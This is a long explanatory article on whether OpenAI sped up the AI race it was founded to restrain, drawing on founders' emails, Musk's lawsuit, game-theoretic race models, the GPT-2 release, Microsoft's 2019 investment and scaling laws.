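# Whether OpenAI accelerated the AI race it was founded to restrain

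## OpenAI's founding aims and what "accelerating the race" means

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a small group of researchers founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They feared that Google would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and then control it alone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Several companies are now racing to build the most capable AI, partly because each fears that a rival will get there first. OpenAI is among the leaders, and one of its founders thinks that creating OpenAI helped speed up the race.

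Musk gave that view in July 2026 in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He described OpenAI as "essentially a counterweight to Google", which he said had "more or less a monopoly on AI" in 2015. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which Musk regards as the current leader. He said the result was "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which "wasn't really my intention". The Indian Express carried the same quotes. The interview took place on 20 July, three days before its publication (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

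Musk's admission is relevant but not conclusive. In the same answer he said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". If so, OpenAI made no special difference and he has little to regret. He also runs his own AI company, and he ended his answer by saying he does so because nobody can stop AI, so one may as well join in. The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, described his new optimism as a choice that "conveniently serves his own interests".

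So his remark leaves open what went faster and how anyone could know that it would have gone slower without OpenAI. It also assumes a particular view of the founders' aims, which are unusually well documented.

### What the founders said they wanted

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made years of the founders' emails public. The earliest important one is from 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". His answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the people building it would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was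 probably worth a conversation.

In late June Altman proposed that the new laboratory's mission be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it.

Testifying in April 2026, Musk traced his worry about Google to a 2015 meeting with its co-founder, Larry Page. He said Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, did not seem to take the risks seriously, and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital beings of the future. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk was suing OpenAI when he gave this account, which is one side of a private conversation. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk had lost a power struggle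 and had "sour grapes". Before the lawsuit, however, Musk had already called himself a "huge idiot" for letting go of OpenAI, as Berger (2023) reported in *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*. The trial therefore did not decide whose account of OpenAI's history was right. Musk said he would appeal.

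Statements from the time are better evidence of the founders' fear that one company or person would control AI than testimony given a decade later. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. That April he told an aide that it was wise to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Sutskever and Brockman shared the worry, and it extended to Musk. When he sought control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI in September 2017, they told him that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms gave him a path to one.

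The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Both drafts described a non-profit that aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, with no obligation to make money. Both promised to spread the technology as widely as possible, so that a few people would not hold all the power. Neither mentioned how fast anyone should develop AI.

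In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It therefore included a stop-and-assist clause, which promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the "cutting edge" of AI capabilities, because OpenAI believed policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient".

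### How far they wanted to slow AI down

The founders only partly set out to restrain an AI race. In his interview, Musk said that he had not aimed to accelerate the race, a weaker claim than *The News International*'s summary that he had hoped to slow it down. The emails from the founding years support the weaker claim.

OpenAI's early correspondence shows signs of restraint. Altman's first email promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June 2015 he was planning a public letter on the constraints the world would need for safety, to be released once the laboratory was under way. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published in its reply to Musk's lawsuit. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy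 the world in a down-to-the-wire race". These are limits on what a laboratory may release and how it should behave near the end of a race, and none of them would have slowed anyone's research in the meantime.

The evidence that OpenAI's founders wanted to win is at least as strong, and it begins early. In February 2016, ten weeks after the announcement, Musk urged his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, because DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what a laboratory needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", including the best AI results each year, a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors in place of 600, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Both emails are from a selection OpenAI made to embarrass Musk, but the second is about as embarrassing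 to OpenAI, which makes it easier to trust.

In May 2015, Altman argued that AI would come whatever he did, which explains how people who worried about a race could plan to join it. On that assumption, a new laboratory would not speed up AI's arrival, and its founders could influence only who got there first and how careful they were. If OpenAI's entry in fact brought AGI forward by several years, it caused a harm that the founders' reasoning had left out, and they would have to weigh that harm against whatever good came from having someone other than Google in front.

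Brockman gave a second part of the reasoning in March 2016, when a magazine's fact-checker asked him whether spreading powerful AI widely was the best protection against a dangerous one. He answered that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any single bad actor in check. That world would have more strong developers than one with Google alone, so the founders did want something that many people would now call a race, or at least part of one.

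### Three things that can accelerate

Much of the disagreement about OpenAI's effect comes from using "accelerating the race" to mean three different things. It can mean a faster *pace*, with the abilities of the best AI systems improving more quickly. It can mean a higher *intensity of competition*, with more developers near the front, closer together, and reacting more strongly to one another. Or it can mean a smaller *safety margin*, with developers spending less time and effort on testing and safeguards before they go further.

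These often move together, but they do not have to. Suppose Laboratory A, working alone, would have a new model running after 36 months and plans another 12 months of testing before releasing it in month 48. Then some of A's researchers leave to start Laboratory B. With fewer people, A needs 40 months to get the model running. But B is only a few months behind, so A cuts its testing to 2 months and releases the model in month 42.

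The pace has fallen, since the best model in the world arrived four months later than it would have otherwise. The intensity of competition has risen from one serious developer to two, and the safety margin has shrunk by ten months. B slowed the science down, but anyone who followed only the release dates would see a model appear six months early and conclude that B had sped it up.

If B instead publishes the results of its safety tests and A's customers start to ask for the same, A may keep its 12 months of testing, or add to them, even though competition is as intense as before. Pace can also rise without a close rival, if computer chips become cheaper or a single rich company doubles its budget.

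Separating these three senses makes the founders' position look less contradictory. They treated pace as something they could not change. They wanted a second strong laboratory, so they accepted, and in a sense sought, more competition. They said, most plainly in the Charter, that they feared losing the safety margin at the very end of the race. In 2015 they do not seem to have asked whether the competition they were adding would erode that margin long before then.

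In 2026 Musk said that AI had accelerated, which sounds like a claim about pace. As evidence, he said that OpenAI had given rise to Anthropic and that Anthropic now leads. That is good evidence that there are more strong competitors, but it supports a claim about pace only if more competitors make the best systems improve faster, and he did not argue that they do.

### How to test a claim about what would have happened

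To say that OpenAI sped something up is to compare the world as it went with a counterfactual, what would probably have happened if OpenAI had not existed or had acted differently. Nobody can observe the second world, but one can reason about it in a disciplined way. It helps to begin with a definite event, such as the day on which some laboratory first had a model that could do a particular job. Then:

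speed-up = (date of the event in the counterfactual) − (date on which it really happened)

If a model arrived in 2020 but would otherwise have arrived in 2022, the speed-up is two years. The speed-up is zero if the model would have arrived in 2020 anyway, even if OpenAI publicized it heavily.

Whether OpenAI accelerated the race depends on which alternative history one compares with the real one. If nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, its people would have worked elsewhere. Sutskever had come from Google and might well have stayed there, so Google would have been stronger, and the contest for researchers that OpenAI's founding set off would not have happened. A much smaller change is to suppose that OpenAI existed and did all its research but never released ChatGPT. One can consistently believe that OpenAI's founding mattered little and the release of ChatGPT mattered a lot, or the reverse.

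OpenAI can cause an advance and still speed it up only slightly. If it publishes an idea in March that Google would have published in April, the world learns of the idea a month sooner. A speed-up can also shrink over time. The chips available to AI developers improve whether or not anyone is using them well, so a world that starts late may have a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but hasn't yet been put to use for AI, and could catch up quickly. A two-year speed-up in 2020 might have shrunk to six months by the time of AGI, and for many safety worries the date of AGI is what matters.

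Of the four kinds of evidence that bear on these estimates, timing is the easiest to get but also the easiest to misread. If a rival changes course in the weeks after an OpenAI release, the release may have been the cause, but other events at the time may also explain the change. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and he took the plan as a reason for OpenAI to change course. Other governments and companies had their own reasons to hurry, so the estimates have to account for what they would have done without OpenAI.

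Participants' statements are good evidence of what they wanted and believed, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which they did not see either. Most of the best-known statements about OpenAI's early years also come from people involved in a lawsuit, so a 2016 email to one colleague is better evidence than a recollection in front of a jury.

Rivals' internal documents would be even stronger evidence, because OpenAI's files can show only what its own people believed about those rivals. If OpenAI made Google hurry, the proof would be Google's managers telling each other to move up a date or skip a test because of something OpenAI had done.

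Forecasts made before an event can help us estimate what would have happened without OpenAI. If informed forecasters expected a certain ability in 2030 and it came in 2023, progress was faster than the trends at the time suggested, although the forecast alone does not show that OpenAI was the reason. Insiders' forecasts should be treated with care. Sutskever predicted in July 2017 that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and there would be convincing chatbots. Robotics is still not solved. Musk told OpenAI's leaders in December 2018 that its chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. If he meant it, he did not expect the laboratory he had helped found to speed up AI progress much. Microsoft's billions, which began to arrive the following year, were the kind of change he had in mind, so his forecast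 may describe OpenAI without that money quite well.

### Why causing something differs from being to blame for it

Even a precise estimate of how much OpenAI sped up the race would not settle whether it was to blame. Blame depends on what the founders could have foreseen, what better options they had, what they had promised, and how many other people's free choices came between their actions and the result. Google's managers decided for themselves how to respond to OpenAI, and so did the investors who funded its rivals.

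Whether OpenAI accelerated the race is a separate question from whether it deserves blame. It might have brought AGI forward by years and deserve little blame, if nobody could have foreseen this or if the realistic alternative was one careless company with no competitor. It might also be to blame for behaving recklessly even if it changed almost nothing because Google was about to do the same, just as someone who fires into a crowd and misses is still to blame for firing. Accelerating the race is harmful only if reaching AGI earlier is worse. Musk himself now expects an "age of amazing abundance", and someone who agreed with him might wish it had come sooner.

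The emails suggest that the founders could have foreseen more than Musk's phrase about his intentions implies. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that giving AI research away was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that being less open would make sense as AGI came nearer, but that sharing was the right strategy for recruiting in the meantime.

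Two years later Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but went on publishing its research, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a far larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right", although he was mainly endorsing Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

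## A second well-funded laboratory, 2015–2018

OpenAI was the second well-funded laboratory, after DeepMind, to aim openly at AGI. Whether its arrival made AI more dangerous depends on how existing competitors react to a newcomer. Researchers have modelled that reaction, and their models can help identify what to look for in the evidence from OpenAI's first three years.

### What a newcomer does in theory

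*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, models how the number of competitors affects safety. The paper came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

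A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be terrible news, so his e would be near 1.

The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters. Skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, which gives it little advantage when µ is large but can let it beat a much more skilled team when µ is small.

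Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains ε·s·e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on trimming their precautions until the gain and the cost are equal. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

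s = µ/(e·n), or s = 1 if µ is at least e·n

chance of disaster = 1 − s

The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling.

When µ = 1 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams each choose a precaution level (s) of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a third team joins, all three choose s = 1/3, and the chance rises to 67 percent. When enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk, but adding a third team raises it to 33 percent.

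Teams may also know their own capability, or everyone's, and the paper has formulas for both. These are the results at e = 1:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 16% | 22% |

An extra team does little harm when skill counts for much more than risk-taking, and it can even help slightly if teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

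When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the runner-up: s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity between teams. A third team makes the race more dangerous on average, because it may turn out to be the new runner-up. But a newcomer that stays in third place does not affect the leader's choice. This matters for OpenAI because some of its own founders thought it was hopelessly behind.

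There is no clock in this model, so it covers the safety margin and leaves out pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's stake. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the total hazard by at least r, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories demand a much larger reduction:

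hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly a head start improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second grows because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

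In the scenario Gan models, going from two laboratories to three shortens the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists from about 28 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same stretch takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Gan fitted the model to the 18-month and 75 percent figures, which came from another group's worked example, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

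Even the direction of the effect depends partly on an assumption. Gan's main version assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from one laboratory to five. The modelled race starts only once AI can automate AI engineering, which was a long way off in 2018, so in this model OpenAI's founding matters if it left one more competitor in the race at that stage.

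Gan's result about openness bears on OpenAI's early promise to share its research. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each would also be advancing a shared frontier, so it would have to take into account all the danger it added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. But this depends on every laboratory doing so, and OpenAI could commit only itself. Sutskever had also planned from the start to share less as AGI came nearer, and in Gan's model private research at that stage gives laboratories a reason to speed up again.

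Both models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize. But the more often a player had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was to wipe out the winnings, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

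Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers chose afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly double the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, and the pattern held in every version of the analysis. Falling behind had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

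The experiment always had two players, so it cannot show what happens when another player joins. If its result carries over to laboratories at all, the relevant evidence would be cases where OpenAI visibly took a risk and Google then took the same one.

### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's founders understood that a new laboratory had to look strong to worry its competitors. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. The founders announced a $1 billion commitment at his suggestion, after he promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

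Most of the pledged money never arrived. In its reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI said that he had donated less than $45 million to the non-profit and that other donors had given more than $90 million, together well under a fifth of the pledge. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting the cost of its computers.

The gap in hardware was even wider. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI research team, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Microsoft's draft terms from September 2016 offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, which was a good discount but far too little computing to close the gap.

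By January 2018 Musk thought the attempt was failing. Karpathy had sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. In the December 2018 email giving OpenAI no chance, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately".

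Musk had a motive to be pessimistic, since he wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla. Brockman gave him a more optimistic account the same day. He said that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, and that he could count only two major demonstrations of working systems in five years. They were DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and OpenAI's bot for one-against-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Brockman was defending his own record, but he was right that a count of papers was a poor measure of OpenAI. The figures for money and computers are harder to dispute.

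Google's managers could not see OpenAI's accounts in 2015, so if they reacted to its founding, they reacted to the announced billion dollars, a famous backer and some excellent researchers. By 2018 they had watched OpenAI for two years and probably had a more accurate idea of its size. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is public, a laboratory that far behind would not have changed the leader's precautions.

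### The contest for researchers

People at DeepMind seem to have reacted first, with offers of money. On 11 December 2015, hours before the announcement, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI huge counter-offers the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were cornering his recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave each member of its founding team another $100,000 on top of a $175,000 salary, and in return asked them to promise to ignore all counter-offers.

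Sutskever was the most important recruit. He had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that in 2012 convinced much of the field that neural networks worked, and had later done influential work on machine translation at Google. On launch day Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. In 2017 Brockman reckoned that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions to OpenAI by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

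Sutskever's move from Google to OpenAI intensified competition, but it could have either sped up or slowed down AI progress. He did the same kind of research he would have done at Google, with far fewer computers but more say over what to try.

The pay figures that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 suggest that OpenAI joined a bidding war for researchers that was already under way. Facebook had verbally offered one member of OpenAI's founding team about $1.25 million a year, and was paying $800,000 to a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person on Google Brain, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Apple, which Brockman called "a bit desperate", was offering people $550,000 in cash. OpenAI's standard new offer was worth about $300,000 including the bonus, so people who joined from these companies often took a pay cut. Musk replied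 "Let's go higher", because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI probably forced Google to pay more to keep a few particular people. But its hiring can't explain the general level of pay, which richer companies had already set. Not everyone it recruited stayed, either. Goodfellow joined OpenAI in 2016, and by January 2018 Brockman was listing him as back at Google.

The rest of the founders' correspondence about DeepMind mostly shows OpenAI reacting to DeepMind. When Musk pressed for quick results in February 2016, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. One of only two hints of influence in the other direction is Brockman's 2018 claim that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If so, OpenAI's arrival had pushed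 DeepMind into a cooperative gesture.

In July 2017 Sutskever reported, with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. This was a small example of the free help to Google that Karpathy warned about six months later. A better training method would have saved DeepMind's researchers some time, but they would very likely have found one before long anyway.

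### Alexander's charge

Some critics think OpenAI's founding immediately ended a chance to avoid a race. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, wrote that in the early 2010s the people working on AI safety wanted above all to avoid one. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they planned to leave it alone and let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Then, he wrote, Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave".

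*The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, describes how Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs the company, hoped to gather the best AI scientists in one team, a little like the Manhattan Project, to build safe superintelligence. A book review on the forum LessWrong quotes Mallaby's account of a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor who also backed OpenAI, heard DeepMind's plans. Hassabis later believed that they had used what they learned "to double-cross him".

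Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his book is a good source for how Hassabis felt, though not for what Musk intended. The May 2015 email also shows that Altman had the idea for a rival laboratory before Musk did, and that he gave Google as the reason.

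Alexander's critics can reply that the plan was in trouble before OpenAI existed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Facebook had offered more money and Musk had tried to buy it. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could promise enough compute. After the sale, DeepMind could go slowly only as long as Google's managers let it. By around 2017 Hassabis was at odds with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose interest in AI was more short-term.

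Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain, a separate team with far more processors, and Facebook had run its own AI laboratory since 2013. Neither Google Brain nor Facebook had any part in Hassabis's plan. The plan seems to have had supporters at DeepMind and among people who worried about AI risk, but hardly any among the companies with the money.

The reply is strong against the idea that DeepMind had the field to itself, but weaker against the narrower claim that a single leader in pursuing AGI might have kept its lead for some years. Google Brain and Facebook were doing AI research, but neither had made AGI its declared purpose, as DeepMind had. The reviewer is not convinced that a race was inevitable and blames Altman and Musk for triggering it, while Mallaby leans towards inevitability. For the years before 2019, one can set that argument aside and ask the simpler question of whether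 anybody at DeepMind sped up.

### What changed before 2019

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's founding alone changed little about how Google and DeepMind developed AI before 2019. Google lost some people to OpenAI, most importantly Sutskever, and the founding apparently prompted a round of counter-offers. Nobody has produced an example from these years of DeepMind or Google shortening a test or bringing forward a project because of OpenAI. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", which suggests they did not think it was catching up. DeepMind kept to its own scientific agenda, and around 2019 it fell behind for a while as a result.

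DeepMind grew quickly in these years, but Google did not need OpenAI as a reason to spend more on it. Karpathy guessed that DeepMind's spending might have doubled between 2016 and early 2018, to around half a billion dollars a year. Google already had a famous success to build on, because DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the European champion in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch. Google also made roughly $20 billion in profit in 2016.

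The founding may have done more harm to trust. Hassabis felt betrayed by people he had invited to help with safety, while Musk was calling him an evil genius. This is the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it can matter more than the number of teams. In the worked example with µ = 1, where nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have no chance of causing disaster. Adding a third team raises the chance to 33 percent, while keeping two teams and raising their enmity to 1 raises it to 50 percent. Those numbers are only illustrative, and Musk had already turned against Hassabis in 2014, when DeepMind chose Google over him. Still, if OpenAI's founding did lasting damage before it had built anything important, it was most likely to relations between people who might later have needed to agree to slow down.

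Google holds most of the missing evidence. It was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, so nearly everything known about DeepMind's reaction comes from its competitors or from Hassabis's recollections. DeepMind's budget requests for 2016 to 2018 would show whether its managers cited OpenAI when they asked Google for more people and processors. Google's retention offers would show whether the payments of December 2015 were a one-off. The records of the safety board that met at SpaceX would be the most useful, because they might show what DeepMind had promised to do slowly and whether anyone there proposed to stop.

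## The GPT models and the spread of scaling, 2018–2022

From 2018 OpenAI put more and more of its effort into large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. It was betting on scaling, which means improving a model by training it with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Google and DeepMind had shown little sign of hurrying because of OpenAI before then, but the GPT models gave them a reason to.

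A laboratory that publishes a result can speed up its rivals without meaning to. If the result shows that a method works, rivals can adopt it with less risk, and if the paper explains the method in detail, they can copy it. If the result also impresses people outside research, a rival's scientists can cite it when asking their managers for a similar budget. The same publication can help some competitors far more than others, since a team that lacks only money gains little from a better method.

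### GPT-2 and the staged release

The GPT models are built on the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. It handles long stretches of text well and trains efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI used it for the first GPT, a model with 117 million parameters, in June 2018. Four months later Google published BERT, another Transformer that learned from a large amount of general text before researchers adapted it to particular tasks. The BERT team made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two directly, so at least some of Google's researchers were already paying attention to OpenAI.

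OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, more than ten times the parameters and data of the first GPT. Without training for any particular task, it could answer questions, summarise and translate a little. It scored 70.7 percent on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, compared with a previous record of 63.7 percent and human scores above 92 percent. Specialised systems were still much better at most practical tasks, but OpenAI expected the scores to rise with more compute and data, and acknowledged that others had published similar hypotheses.

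OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, training data and training code. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners. It released the full model in November.

The delay limited access to GPT-2 but did little to stop the idea from spreading. OpenAI admitted from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would. It also thought nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". That August two graduate students at Brown University published a copy, trained on computers that Google let them use for free. In September the chipmaker Nvidia published Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and a design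 much like GPT-2's, and released the code. One of the Brown students later said that with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. Nvidia sells chips for training such models, so it had its own reason to make large ones easier to build.

GPT-2 gave rivals little they could not have worked out for themselves. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academic specialists in language processing had reacted largely negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. If they were right about the first point, OpenAI had revealed no new method. Their second point supports the view that OpenAI accelerated the race, since a model that its makers call too risky to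 release attracts more attention than an ordinary paper, including from people who control budgets.

### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

Microsoft announced in July 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Its reasons are on record because emails between its executives came out when the US Department of Justice later sued Google for abusing its dominance in search. The most important is one that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent on 12 June 2019 to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, in an exchange headed "Thoughts on OpenAI".

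In Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted that he had dismissed the leading laboratories' work while they were competing over "game-playing stunts". He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Microsoft's computing systems were not good enough, so it took about six months to train its own copy of BERT's larger version, a 340-million-parameter model whose design Google had published. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, giving it a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott could see the results in Google's search engine, where one measure of question answering had just jumped by 10 percentage points. He was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

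Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her that it explained "why I want us to do this". Later press accounts trace the deal to this exchange. Confino (2024) credited it with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, and Engadget headlined its story *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*.

The email suggests that Microsoft was mainly worried about Google. Scott listed OpenAI beside DeepMind and Google Brain among the laboratories whose ambition impressed him, but his detailed complaints are all about BERT. The public parts of the email do not mention GPT-2, though much of it is blacked out. Microsoft funded a far larger OpenAI model because it was afraid of falling behind Google, and it would have had the same fear if OpenAI had never existed. It would then probably have spent more on its own AI teams, which Scott described as very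 small and slow to scale up, or looked for another partner.

### What the scaling laws told everyone

OpenAI gave the clearest argument for larger models in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and measured each one's loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They found that it fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. If the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data, the rule is:

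new loss = old loss × (old compute / new compute)^0.05

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

The curve held over a range in which the largest amount of compute was about a hundred million times the smallest, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end. A company could therefore train a few small, cheap models and estimate how well a very expensive one would predict text before paying for it. This made scaling less of a gamble and easier to defend to a finance department, even though the returns looked very poor.

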